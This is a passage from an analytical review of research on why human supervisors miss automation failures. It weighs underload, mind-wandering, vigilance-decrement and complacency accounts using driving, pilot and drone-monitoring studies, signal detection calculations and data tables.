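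This makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke or peculiar to experienced drivers. But it is still unclear what the attention ratio measures, because novices and experts alike may look back at the road more often when they are steering, and this habit could produce the same result in both groups.

### Braking when the automation fails

To find out whether shrunken capacity matters, an experimenter has to make something go wrong. *I thought you were driving!*, another chapter of the same book, presents an experiment on automation failure with learners and experienced drivers as the culmination of the series. Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, reported braking reaction times for skilled and unskilled drivers at two levels of automation. These times seemed strikingly longer than in manual driving.

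However, the manual figures came from earlier data, not from a manual group in the same experiment, so differences between the drivers or the events they faced could account for part of the gap. A supervising driver may also brake late because she expects the car to slow down by itself, even if her attentional capacity has not shrunk.

The results for cruise control may be hard to reconcile with MART. In the failure study that Young describes, which is probably the same experiment, some drivers had only their speed and distance automated, while others had automatic steering as well. Young and Stanton report the longer reaction times for the automated conditions in general. But in 2002, cruise control alone had hardly changed scores on the second task. If it hardly changes workload, it should hardly shrink capacity either, and drivers using only cruise control should have braked about as quickly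 as those controlling their own speed. If they were much slower, something other than low workload must have delayed them. An obvious candidate is their expectation that the car would brake.

MART can explain why the skilled drivers' habit of braking protected them. A habitual response takes little attention, so a driver could still brake after her attentional capacity had shrunk. But she could also still brake if her attention had drifted to something else.

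### How fast capacity falls and recovers

Young and Stanton (2006), in *The decay of malleable attentional resources theory*, plotted drivers' attentional resources over time in a vehicle automation experiment. Underloaded drivers' resources fell significantly within the first minute. This surprised Young and Stanton, who had expected some lag while capacity adjusted to the lower demand.

Such a rapid fall would make the theory more worrying in practice, since even a short automated stretch of road could leave a driver unprepared. It would also help distinguish MART from explanations in which performance declines gradually, over roughly Bainbridge's half-hour. If shrinking capacity is the main reason people handle failures badly, they should be noticeably worse by the second minute and need not get much worse with more time on watch.

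But the speed of the change also fits the explanation based on where drivers look. A driver can start looking at the second task for longer as soon as she realises that the car is steering itself, so there is no reason to expect a lag. Young and Stanton expected a lag from a real change in capacity.

Recovery matters just as much to the theory, because shrinkage does no harm if capacity returns in time. Young says researchers are still investigating how quickly it returns. The target in vehicle technology is for drivers to recover in 10 to 15 seconds, but he reports that full re-engagement can take up to a minute. However, the driver may also have to put her hands back on the wheel and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, which would take time even if all her attention were available. The theory needs a measurement of how long capacity itself takes to return.

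### Tests by other researchers

MART has had some influence outside the group that proposed it. According to Young and Stanton, Bailey and Scerbo treated it as credible in a study of people supervising reliable automation. Straussberger and colleagues cited reduced attentional capacity as a possible consequence of monotonous work in air traffic control. This second use is weak support, since all the rival theories also try to explain poor performance in monotonous work.

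de Winter, Stanton and colleagues ran two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, at four levels of automation from manual control to highly automated driving. Automation generally improved scores on a second task, and drivers often missed some of the failures. This supports the finding that automation leaves people more time for other things, although it is not fully independent, because Stanton worked on both sets of experiments. Higher scores on a second task are also what one would expect from drivers whose capacity had stayed the same. Missed failures do not show a loss of capacity either, since drivers may have been attending to the second task when the failures happened.

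A more convincing test would use a measure of capacity that does not depend on glances. Young suggests that measuring blood flow in the brain may eventually provide one. The experimenter would then have to show that the drivers whose capacity fell most also handled a sudden failure worst. Without this link, capacity and performance might both decline under automation for separate reasons.

### Low demand or automation?

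In 2021, Young raised the possibility that MART, and perhaps underload in general, is specific to automation. In 2024, he likewise said that the underload problem is mainly tied to automation. He reasons that even an easy task usually requires some active engagement when no machine is doing it, which makes it harder to disengage completely.

This concession changes MART's central claim, which was originally that low demand shrinks attentional capacity. If people keep their full capacity during an easy manual task but lose some of it during an equally undemanding automated one, low demand cannot be the cause. Some other feature of supervision, such as having no actions to perform, would have to be responsible. Restricting the theory to automation would also exclude one of Young's own examples of underload, the 2016 Croydon tram derailment, in which the driver was operating the tram by hand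 on a long, straight section of track.

An experiment could separate the two possibilities by matching the number of events people handle per minute with and without automation. One group would steer by hand along an empty, nearly straight road, and the other would supervise an automated car on a busier road. Both would then face the same sudden emergency. If low demand shrinks capacity, both groups should struggle equally, but if only the supervisors struggle, the cause is more likely to be the loss of active control.

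## The view that attention turns to unrelated thoughts

On this view, supervisors miss automation failures because their minds wander. A driver whose car has steered itself for an hour may be wide awake and have her full attentional capacity, but be using most of it to plan her weekend. If so, her attention could return as soon as she notices that something is wrong, whereas if Young and Stanton are right, her capacity has to recover before she can cope with an emergency.

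Dehais and colleagues think mind wandering is a problem for theories that treat attention as a limited resource. These theories explain why a long, demanding task might exhaust people, but not why their minds wander during an undemanding one such as passive monitoring. *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2014) describes one reply: unrelated thoughts also take up attention, and people have more of them during easy tasks because those tasks leave more attention free.

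This explains why a supervisor's mind wanders, but not why she misses anything. Suppose supervising takes 15 of the driver's 100 units of attention and planning her weekend takes 60 (the numbers are again invented). She still has 25 units left, so she should notice the brake lights. Mind wandering can do harm only if it takes attention that monitoring needs, dulls her perception of the road, or is hard to break off when the emergency comes.

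### Habit, weak control and better things to think about

In *Oops!*, Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) studied everyday slips such as throwing away the vegetables and keeping the peelings. They thought many of these slips happen when a person stops attending to a routine and carries on automatically. To produce such slips in the laboratory, they devised the sustained attention to response task (SART). People see 225 digits, one every 1.15 seconds, and press a key for every digit except 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so they have to keep their mind on the task to avoid pressing for the 25 threes.

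A group of 25 healthy people made between four and five wrong presses each, on average. Robertson and colleagues found that responses sped up just before an error, as one would expect if people had begun pressing automatically. Volunteers who made more errors also tended to have more everyday slips, according to both themselves and a relative or friend, but the correlations were weak, at 0.27 and 0.29.

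Someone who presses quickly also has less time to stop, even if her attention is fully on the task. Robertson and colleagues admitted that in this task it is hard to separate a failure to stop from a lapse of attention. The task is also the reverse of most monitoring, in which a supervisor rarely has to act. It is more like the work of the train operator at Notting Hill Gate, who closed the doors at every station, than that of a driver who has done nothing for an hour.

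Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, combined the idea that unrelated thoughts use up attention with the idea that people fail to control them. On their account, total attention stays constant and mind wandering is the default state. People must exert control to keep their attention on a task, and this control weakens over time. The driver's weekend plans might then take up 90 units of attention instead of 60, leaving 10 for a task that needs 15. The account also fits the observation that people can recover quickly after a short break, which would be surprising if they had exhausted their attention.

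*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) summarises a 2013 economic account by Kurzban and colleagues, in which people turn to other thoughts when they feel their attention would be more useful elsewhere. They learn how often something happens, then weigh the likely reward for watching against the opportunity cost, the value of whatever else they could be doing or thinking about.

Suppose the driver believes that the automation fails once in 10,000 minutes and that missing a failure would lose her 1,000 points on her own scale. A minute of watching is then worth 0.1 points. If a minute spent planning her weekend is worth 0.2 points, her mind will wander. If she believed that the automation failed once in 1,000 minutes, a minute of watching would be worth 1 point and she would keep watching. She does not have to do this calculation consciously, and she may get it badly wrong, since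 she can only guess how often a very reliable system fails.

These two accounts make different predictions. If control weakens with time, even an experienced supervisor's mind should wander more as the watch goes on. If people weigh the value of watching, an experienced supervisor's mind should wander from the start, but less if the machine fails more often.

### How thought probes work

Researchers measure mind wandering with thought probes, in which they interrupt a person during a task and ask whether her thoughts just beforehand were on the task or on something else. She usually answers by choosing from a few categories, and the share of off-task answers estimates how much of the time her mind was wandering. Probes have an advantage over asking people to report whenever they notice themselves daydreaming, because people often do not notice. Schooler and two colleagues found this with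 people reading passages of *War and Peace* who expected a comprehension test.

Probes usually come about two minutes apart, and a person's mind may wander and return in between. Casner and Schooler note that there is little evidence on how long such episodes last. A single session also gives only a rough estimate of how often one person's mind wanders. If someone's mind wanders 40 per cent of the time and she answers 20 probes, she could easily give anywhere from 4 to 12 off-task answers by chance.

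Probes can also change what they measure. Asking a pilot about his thoughts may remind him of his duties, so an experimenter cannot ask at the moment a signal is due. People may be reluctant to admit to daydreaming at work, especially if they think someone is assessing them. Someone who has just noticed her mistake may infer from it that her mind was elsewhere, in which case her report is a result of the mistake rather than evidence of its cause.

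### What airline pilots think about

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 airline pilots to fly a descent towards New York in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had to cross two points at set altitudes. They were free to let the flight computer manage the descent or to work out for themselves when to start down and select each altitude. Every two minutes, eight times in all, the experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated.

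| Situation at the probe | Task at hand | Flight in general | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% (5 of 24) |
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% (21 of 120) |
| Missing the required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Meeting it | 26% | 53% | 21% (24 of 116) |
| Hands on the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% (1 of 43) |
| Hands off | 24% | 52% | 25% (25 of 101) |

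When pilots used more automation, they thought ahead about the flight more, as its designers would hope, and their minds wandered no more often. Their minds wandered when the flight was going well and they had no manual task. But the comparison between levels of automation is weak. Pilots were using the lower level at only 24 probes, and they may have chosen it when they expected trouble, which would have kept their minds on the flight.

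In a 2015 study, Casner and Schooler put 16 experienced airline pilots in the role of pilot monitoring, the crew member who watches while the other flies. Each had to call out nine altitudes as the aircraft descended. Even with an experimenter sitting behind them, the pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent. Their performance did not get worse over watches that averaged 16.5 minutes. When probed about their thoughts, they reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 36 per cent of the time, and at least as often at the start of a watch as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom the job needs their attention, so their minds can wander from the start. This fits the opportunity-cost account better than the idea that control gradually weakens, although a quarter of an hour may be too short for control to weaken much.

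The pilots also took turns flying and monitoring. When the automation was doing most of the work, they spent similar amounts of time talking or operating equipment in both roles. But they reported unrelated thoughts at 21 per cent of probes when they were the pilot flying and at 41 per cent when they were monitoring. Casner and Schooler suspect that the monitoring role makes pilots feel less involved. The difference may be smaller, because elsewhere their paper gives 34 of 102 probes (33 per cent) for what seems to be the same monitoring condition. If the difference is real, low demand cannot fully explain the unrelated thoughts, since demand was about equally low in both roles.

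### Wandering minds and reliable machines

If people's minds wander because watching seems of little use, reliable automation should make them wander more. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested this with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory where the experiment took place. Each supervised a simulated drone for about 45 minutes on each of two days. An obstacle appeared in the drone's path roughly every 45 seconds, and the autopilot steered to avoid it. The volunteers clicked a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre. If the autopilot turned the wrong way, they had to press another button to avoid a collision. The autopilot made 5 errors in 67 encounters on one day and 27 on the other.

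The volunteers trusted the autopilot less on the unreliable day, rating their trust at 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.8 on the reliable day, and they found the unreliable day slightly more demanding. But their minds wandered about equally often on both days. Unrelated thoughts increased with time, from 30 per cent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten.

This result counts against the opportunity-cost account and the idea that trust in a machine frees attention for daydreaming. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), by the same researchers, had suggested that complacency might lead to mind wandering, but allowed that the influence might run the other way. The later result shows no sign of a link in either direction.

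However, the test had only sixteen volunteers, too few to rule out a modest effect. Even the more reliable autopilot failed in 7 per cent of encounters, so it was much less reliable than the systems that worry safety researchers, and the volunteers had less than an hour to learn to rely on it. Nothing was at stake if they missed a collision, so watching may have seemed equally unrewarding on both days. They also had to click to acknowledge manoeuvres equally often with both autopilots.

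Gouraud and colleagues wonder whether the real cause is a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions produce the result. People who do not feel in control may stop caring about the task and turn to something more interesting. This would explain why the pilots' minds wandered more when they were monitoring the automation than when they were in charge of it. Nobody measured agency in either experiment, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

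The rise over time fits the control-failure account, but studies do not consistently find it. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* describes a later experiment by the same group in which people also monitored a drone, but the rate of mind wandering stayed mostly stable. One suggested explanation was that participants knew how long the session would last and made a fresh effort in the second half. If so, motivation can offset the weakening of control, and a supervisor on an eight-hour shift may have less motivation than a volunteer who is nearly finished.

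### Whether mind wandering causes the misses

When an altitude callout fell due, the monitoring pilots in the 2015 study were sometimes thinking about something else, but the experimenter could not ask at that moment. Casner and Schooler therefore used the probes just before and just after. The probes before a callout did not predict whether the pilot would make it, but those after it did, in a surprising way. During arrival, each callout leads straight to the next. During approach, pilots wait for instructions from air traffic control and have breaks in between. Counts are available for 116 callouts:

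| Phase | Callouts made, if the next report was on task | Callouts made, if the next report was off task |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 53 of 58 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

The arrival figures are consistent with mind wandering causing missed callouts but don't establish it, because the reports of mind wandering that were associated with misses came after the misses. Casner and Schooler suggest that the earlier probes may have reminded pilots of the coming callout and so hidden a link between earlier mind wandering and misses. That is possible, but something else, such as boredom with the exercise, could also have made a pilot both miss a callout and daydream a minute later. On approach, pilots more likely made the callout, saw that they had nothing to do for a while and then let their minds wander.

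Continuous tasks give better evidence. In *Mind wandering and motor control*, Kam, Dao and colleagues (2012) had people follow a target by hand and occasionally asked whether their attention was on the task. They concluded that off-task thinking disrupts the small adjustments people make as they go. Gouraud and colleagues point out that people who noticed they were tracking badly would correct the error, so they are unlikely to have reported mind wandering as an excuse. Fatigue could still have caused both the poor tracking and the mind wandering.

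There is also physiological evidence that mind wandering dulls perception. In the drone experiment, volunteers' pupils averaged 3.75 millimetres across just before they reported unrelated thoughts, compared with 3.93 millimetres when they were focused. They also blinked more often when their minds wandered, and each blink briefly interrupts vision. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites recordings in which alpha waves, a brain rhythm linked to the suppression of incoming signals, were stronger at the back of the head during mind wandering. These measures don't rely on people's judgement of their own performance, though researchers still need people to report when their minds have wandered. Pupil size is a poor marker by itself, because some studies have found larger pupils during mind wandering.

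The kinds of signal that people miss also provide evidence. If a supervisor's sight or judgement has become less acute, she should miss faint signals but still catch obvious ones. If her attention sometimes leaves the task, she should occasionally miss even the most obvious signal, which researchers call a lapse. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that one study of long watches found more lapses, lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to report a signal. Later studies with the same method confirmed that lapses and reluctance reliably predict the decline, but did not confirm this for the loss of sensitivity. This supports the view that attention goes elsewhere, although people could also lapse because they blinked, looked away or nodded off.

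None of these studies changed how much people's minds wandered while keeping the task the same. To do so, an experimenter could give half the participants an absorbing personal problem to think about before the watch and the other half something dull. If the first group reported more mind wandering when probed and also missed more failures, mind wandering would be a cause of the misses. The probes would have to be timed well away from the failures so that they did not remind participants to monitor.

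### When wandering does no harm

People seem to have some control over when their minds wander. Seli and colleagues (2018) found that people adjust their mind wandering when they expect a task's demands to change. Casner and Schooler's pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 43 per cent of probes during breaks between callouts and at 30 per cent when a callout was coming up.

Pilots on approach showed only a slight tendency to save off-task thoughts for breaks. Casner and Schooler report that 84 per cent of these thoughts (32 of 38) fell within breaks, but so did 81 of the 110 probes, so about 28 of the 38 would have done so by chance. Knowing when a callout was due helped pilots time their thoughts. A driver cannot do the same because she does not know when the automation will fail.

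Even badly timed mind wandering may be harmless if the failure stays visible long enough. The volunteers in the drone experiment detected about nine in ten autopilot errors on both days, although their minds often wandered. When the drone came too close to an obstacle, an orange circle appeared around the obstacle, and the volunteers had 15 seconds to respond before the collision.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a supervisor's mind wanders for a fraction f of the time, in episodes of t seconds, and she notices nothing during an episode but everything outside one. A failure gives her w seconds to react. If w is shorter than t, she misses the failure only when it starts early enough in an episode for all w seconds to pass before her attention returns:

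chance of a miss = f × (t − w) ÷ t

If an operator's mind wanders 40 per cent of the time in 20-second episodes (an invented figure, since nobody knows the usual length), she will miss 10 per cent of failures that she has 15 seconds to notice and 34 per cent of those that she has 3 seconds to notice. She will miss none if she has longer than 20 seconds. The model overestimates how many failures she will miss during these episodes, because people whose minds are wandering still notice some things. It also leaves out the time she needs to work out what has gone wrong. But it suggests that the same amount of mind-wandering could be almost harmless in a control room, where a process may take minutes to go wrong, and dangerous in a car following closely behind another.

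## The view that watching for rare events is hard work

Resource-depletion theorists argue that watching continuously for a rare event is demanding work that uses up attention faster than it recovers, so the watcher misses more events as time passes. They reject the assumption, found in mind-wandering accounts, that a supervisor with little to do has attention to spare. If they are right, a supervisor who looks idle might be overworked, and "underload" would be the wrong word for her condition.

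### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were trained and motivated, but Guidetti and colleagues report that they began to miss submarines after only half an hour. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in 0.3-inch steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

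Although the double jumps were easy to see, detections fell by 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes, then less steeply for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The steepest fall came within the first half-hour, whereas Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest that people watch well until then. The decrement typically sets in within 15 minutes, but *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 article on signal detection, describes a task in which it appears within three. People watch a stream of images and respond only when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest.

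The smooth curve is an average, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that few individuals follow it, so a particular supervisor's lapses may come at irregular times. The review also discusses Hancock's argument that the decrement arises largely because experimenters impose the watch on people. It counters that similar failures occur in surveillance and military monitoring. But it also cites a study of mammogram reading, where much more is at stake than in a laboratory, that found no decline over time in readers' ability to detect signs of cancer.

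### How watching could use up attention

Suppose a watcher starts with 100 units of attention, uses up three per minute and recovers two. If she needs 70 units to tell a signal from an ordinary event, her detection will start to suffer after 30 minutes. A faster task that used up five units per minute would bring her to that point in ten. (The numbers are again invented.)

Young and Stanton also believe that a supervisor's capacity falls, but they blame too little demand rather than too much. If they are right, more work should restore her capacity, but if watching is exhausting her, more work should make things worse and she needs a rest.

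Some of the best evidence for depletion comes from speeding up the task. Guidetti and colleagues credit Parasuraman with showing that the decrement depends on how fast ordinary events arrive, even though the watcher does not have to respond to them. This is hard to explain if she fails because too little is happening. However, extra ordinary events also make signals a smaller share of what she sees. If ten signals appear in ten minutes, doubling the event rate from 20 to 40 per minute halves their share from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Unless the experimenter adds signals to compensate, the watcher may miss more of them because she expects them less.

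Depletion theorists also expect performance to decline more steeply if a watcher has to remember what a normal event looks like instead of comparing two things on the screen. Results are mixed. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and colleagues in which people looked for digits that were slightly too small. Performance fell more steeply when they could compare two digits side by side than when they had to remember the previous pair.

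It is also unclear what runs out. Helton and Russell (2015) say that the theory concerns specific mental processes that control attention, not a general supply of willpower. Others look for a physical resource. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) based the conclusion in their title, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, on neural measures as well as performance and questionnaires. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, say that blood flows faster in the brain at the start of a watch and then slows, more so in tasks that rely on memory.

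Blood carries glucose to the brain, so slower flow could mean that the brain is running short of fuel. But a brain that has stopped working hard would also need less blood, so the slower flow could be a result of disengagement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also mentions reports that low blood sugar has no effect on sustained attention. The fuel explanation could still hold if the brain draws on glycogen, a separate energy store, but the review says that researchers need more evidence before treating this as a cause of the decrement.

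### Whether people find watching hard

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested Robertson and colleagues' view that repetition makes people mindless. If watchers miss signals because they have stopped trying, they should not find the task demanding. The researchers had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A picture appeared every three seconds for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. In one picture in 20, one of the small dots was too far from the centre, meaning the part was damaged.

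Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for good parts and held back for damaged ones, as in Robertson's task. This arrangement should have made them more mindless. After the watch, half of each group rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The rest completed a stress questionnaire before and after the watch.

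Detections declined in both groups, and the average workload ratings were almost identical. Both averages were near the upper end of the scale, far above the ratings that other students gave to sorting cards by suit. After the watch, students in both groups scored above the questionnaire's norms for distress and worried more about how well they were doing than they had at the start. Grier and colleagues add that in an earlier study, absent-minded people detected as many signals as others on an ordinary watch but rated it as more demanding, which may be because they had to work harder to keep up.

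These ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people drift through a watch without noticing or caring. But only 16 students in each group rated their workload, too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups. The card sorting lasted four minutes and the watch lasted 50, so some of the gap in workload may be due to the difference in length. Students' engagement was also below the norm after the watch, as one would expect if they had partly withdrawn from the task.

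The larger difficulty is that a workload rating does not show what the effort was for. In de Waard's scheme, a person with very little to do may work hard just to stay in a fit state for the task. A student could put little effort into comparing the dots and a great deal into bringing her attention back to them. Guidetti and colleagues note that mindlessness theorists give a similar explanation, that switching from a mindless to a mindful state is itself hard work. The ratings therefore show that watching can feel hard even when little happens, but not that detecting signals used up the students' attention.

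Watching does not always feel this hard, either: in Szalma and Teo's experiment, students on the easiest watch gave the lowest workload ratings.

### Seeing less well or growing more cautious

Depletion theorists usually claim that a tired watcher becomes worse at telling signals from ordinary events. A drop in detections does not establish this, because she may see the signals as well as before but have become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal, and that she responds when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called her criterion. Her sensitivity, d', is how far apart signals and ordinary events lie on this scale of evidence. Researchers estimate both from her hits (the share of signals she reports) and her false alarms (the share of ordinary events she reports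 as signals):

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(2.3%) is −2. A higher c means the watcher is more cautious.

In this invented example, a watcher's hit rate falls from 84.1 to 69.1 per cent. The last two columns show different reasons for the fall.

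| | Start of the watch | End, if she is only more cautious | End, if she is only less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| False alarms | 2.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| z(hits) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z(false alarms) | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The cautious watcher can tell signals from ordinary events as well as she could at the start, but she needs more evidence before she responds. An experimenter has to count false alarms as well as hits to distinguish her from a watcher who has lost sensitivity.

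False alarms are often too rare to show whether a watcher has become less sensitive or only more cautious. Suppose she makes none in 190 ordinary events at the start and none at the end. The number cannot fall below zero, so it would not reveal any increase in caution. The formula for d' also cannot be applied, because z(0) is minus infinity. If the experimenter counts half a false alarm in each period instead, z(false alarms) is about −2.8 both times. The fall in hits from 84.1 to 69.1 per cent then makes d' appear to drop from 3.8 to 3.3, even if the watcher has only become more cautious.

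### The dispute over sensitivity

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the evidence for lost sensitivity was of this kind. They ran an online experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. To produce more false alarms, they gave some participants lures, such as "canary", "lobster" and "walrus". Participants detected fewer four-legged animals over time, but they also responded to fewer lures, as one would expect if they were becoming more cautious. A standard index of sensitivity fell sharply over the watch, but sensitivity did not decline when the researchers calculated it from the lures alone.

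Fraulini and colleagues replied that a meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and others had found a substantial and consistent loss of sensitivity. They pointed out that very low false alarm rates also distort estimates of the criterion, so those estimates are no better as evidence of caution. They also objected to the lures. With signals, lures and ordinary words, a watcher may use two thresholds and could become worse at telling apart any of three pairs of categories. Comparing signals only with lures leaves out the ordinary words, which were most of what she had to watch.

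Their point about the criterion is fair, but the meta-analysis does not answer the criticism, because averaging 42 studies will not remove an error that many of them share. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that watchers may grow more cautious, so the disagreement was about whether watchers also lose sensitivity.

The same five researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory, showing 130 students the same words for about 12 minutes (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). Detections fell overall, though students shown lures recovered somewhat after the third of the five periods. False alarms also fell, and the students became more cautious. Their sensitivity rose over time on every measure, perhaps because they improved at the task.

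This is notable coming from critics of the original study, but it does not settle what happens in longer watches or when signals are hard to see. Claypoole and colleagues warned against drawing broad conclusions about vigilance from the lure-based measures.

### Lapses as a further possibility

d' and c both assume that the watcher is attending to every event, so the formulas will treat misses caused by lapses as a change in sensitivity, caution or both.

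Researchers separate greater caution, lower sensitivity and lapses by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it, which produces an S-shaped curve. Greater caution shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people miss some signals however strong they are.

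McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves for the first and last parts of a visual watch by 99 young adults and found all three changes. Gyles and colleagues (2021), a team that included both researchers, replicated the study online and found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of greater caution, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani also worked on a replication whose plans were registered in advance. In that study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses.

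*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, describes a larger study that tried to create the conditions under which sensitivity should fall. In it, 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, against a flickering background. They became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis also traced the apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

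McCarley and Yamani's work is more persuasive because it weakened one of their own findings. The newer studies make falling sensitivity a poor general explanation of the decrement, though they do not prove that sensitivity never falls. Depletion theorists could still say that a tired watcher lapses because she has run out of attention. They would then need another way to distinguish exhaustion from mind wandering, since both would lower the top of the curve.

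### Whether supervision is underload

If supervisors lose sensitivity because watching exhausts them, they are suffering from a slow form of overload. Clearer displays and rest should then help, while an extra task to keep them busy should make the problem worse. But a loss of sensitivity would not by itself prove exhaustion, because low arousal might also dull perception.

Greater caution need not involve overload or underload. Fraulini and colleagues describe expectancy theory, in which people learn from experience how often signals occur and adjust their responses to match. This can be quite sensible. If correct responses have no cost, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is:

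best c = ln[(ordinary events ÷ signals) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d'

In Grier and colleagues' task, there were 19 good parts for every damaged one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion for a watcher with a d' of 3 is about 0.98. The cautious watcher in the earlier example, who moved from 0.5 to 1.0, therefore ended up very close to the best criterion. If only one event in 10,000 were a signal, her best criterion would be about 3.1, and she would catch 6 per cent of the signals.

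For a driver, missing a failure can do far more harm than braking unnecessarily, so she should be much readier to intervene than this. But if she has seen hundreds of hours of faultless automation, she may demand too much evidence before she intervenes. This could happen even if she had plenty of attention left, because the cause would be the rarity of failures. As with complacency, it would be easy to mistake this for underload.

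Lapses fit the ordinary idea of underload best, since a bored or daydreaming supervisor would be expected to have them. But the people who judged marks 40 times a minute also lapsed more over time, and they hardly had too little to do. An airport baggage inspector may face a similar stream of decisions. Applying the same results to a driver on an empty motorway would require evidence that she makes judgements at anything like that rate.

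## The view that competing tasks cause missed failures

On this view, people miss automation failures because they are busy with other work and trust the automation to work unsupervised. A driver following directions through an unfamiliar town may hardly notice what the automated steering is doing, even if she is wide awake, has her full attentional capacity and is thinking about the journey. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues developed this account from experiments with simulated flight.

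On this view, other tasks take attention that monitoring needs, and trust in the automation determines which task people neglect. Someone with three things to do will neglect the one that seems to run well without them. If this is right, people should detect more failures when they have nothing else to do. They should also detect more when they have reason to distrust the automation, even if they are just as busy.

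### Two manual tasks and an automated one

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports what seems to be the first of the two experiments in the 1993 paper on complacency. Twenty-four adults each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. If the automation detected this, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

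| Automation | Faults it caught in each ten minutes | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | Alternately 9 and 14 | Alternately 7 and 2 |

The researchers expected people to become complacent about a machine whose reliability stayed constant, even if that reliability was low. They took this idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed attitude to something when they first encounter it, and that the attitude strengthens if it behaves the same way each time.

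The results matched the prediction over four half-hour sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later period people with variable automation detected more of its failures. They soon detected more than 80 per cent, while detection stayed low in the constant group. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the automation stopped working altogether. The constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group, although both had detected faults equally well when they practised the task by hand.

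The reliability of the constant automation made no significant difference. This is surprising, because people with the less reliable version faced seven failures every ten minutes and had good reason to distrust it. One possible explanation is that the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed the failure, so people who missed most of the failures may not have realised how many there were. But if the groups were of equal size, only six people used each version of the constant automation, too few to rule out a real difference.

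The instructions may also have lowered detection. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated, but added that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Both groups received the same instructions, so this cannot explain why the variable group did better. But because of these instructions, the experiment may exaggerate how much people neglect a machine when they can choose their own priorities.

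A more serious problem for this view is that Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the manual tasks. If those tasks were competing with the gauges for attention, the variable group should have done worse at them, because it watched the gauges more closely. They concluded that the variable group had not taken attention away from the manual tasks. If so, the constant group could apparently have monitored much better without doing worse at the manual tasks, so their trust in the machine must have mattered more than how busy they were. However, the manual scores may have been too crude to reveal a small decline. In another experiment in the same report, fuel scores varied so much between people that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant.

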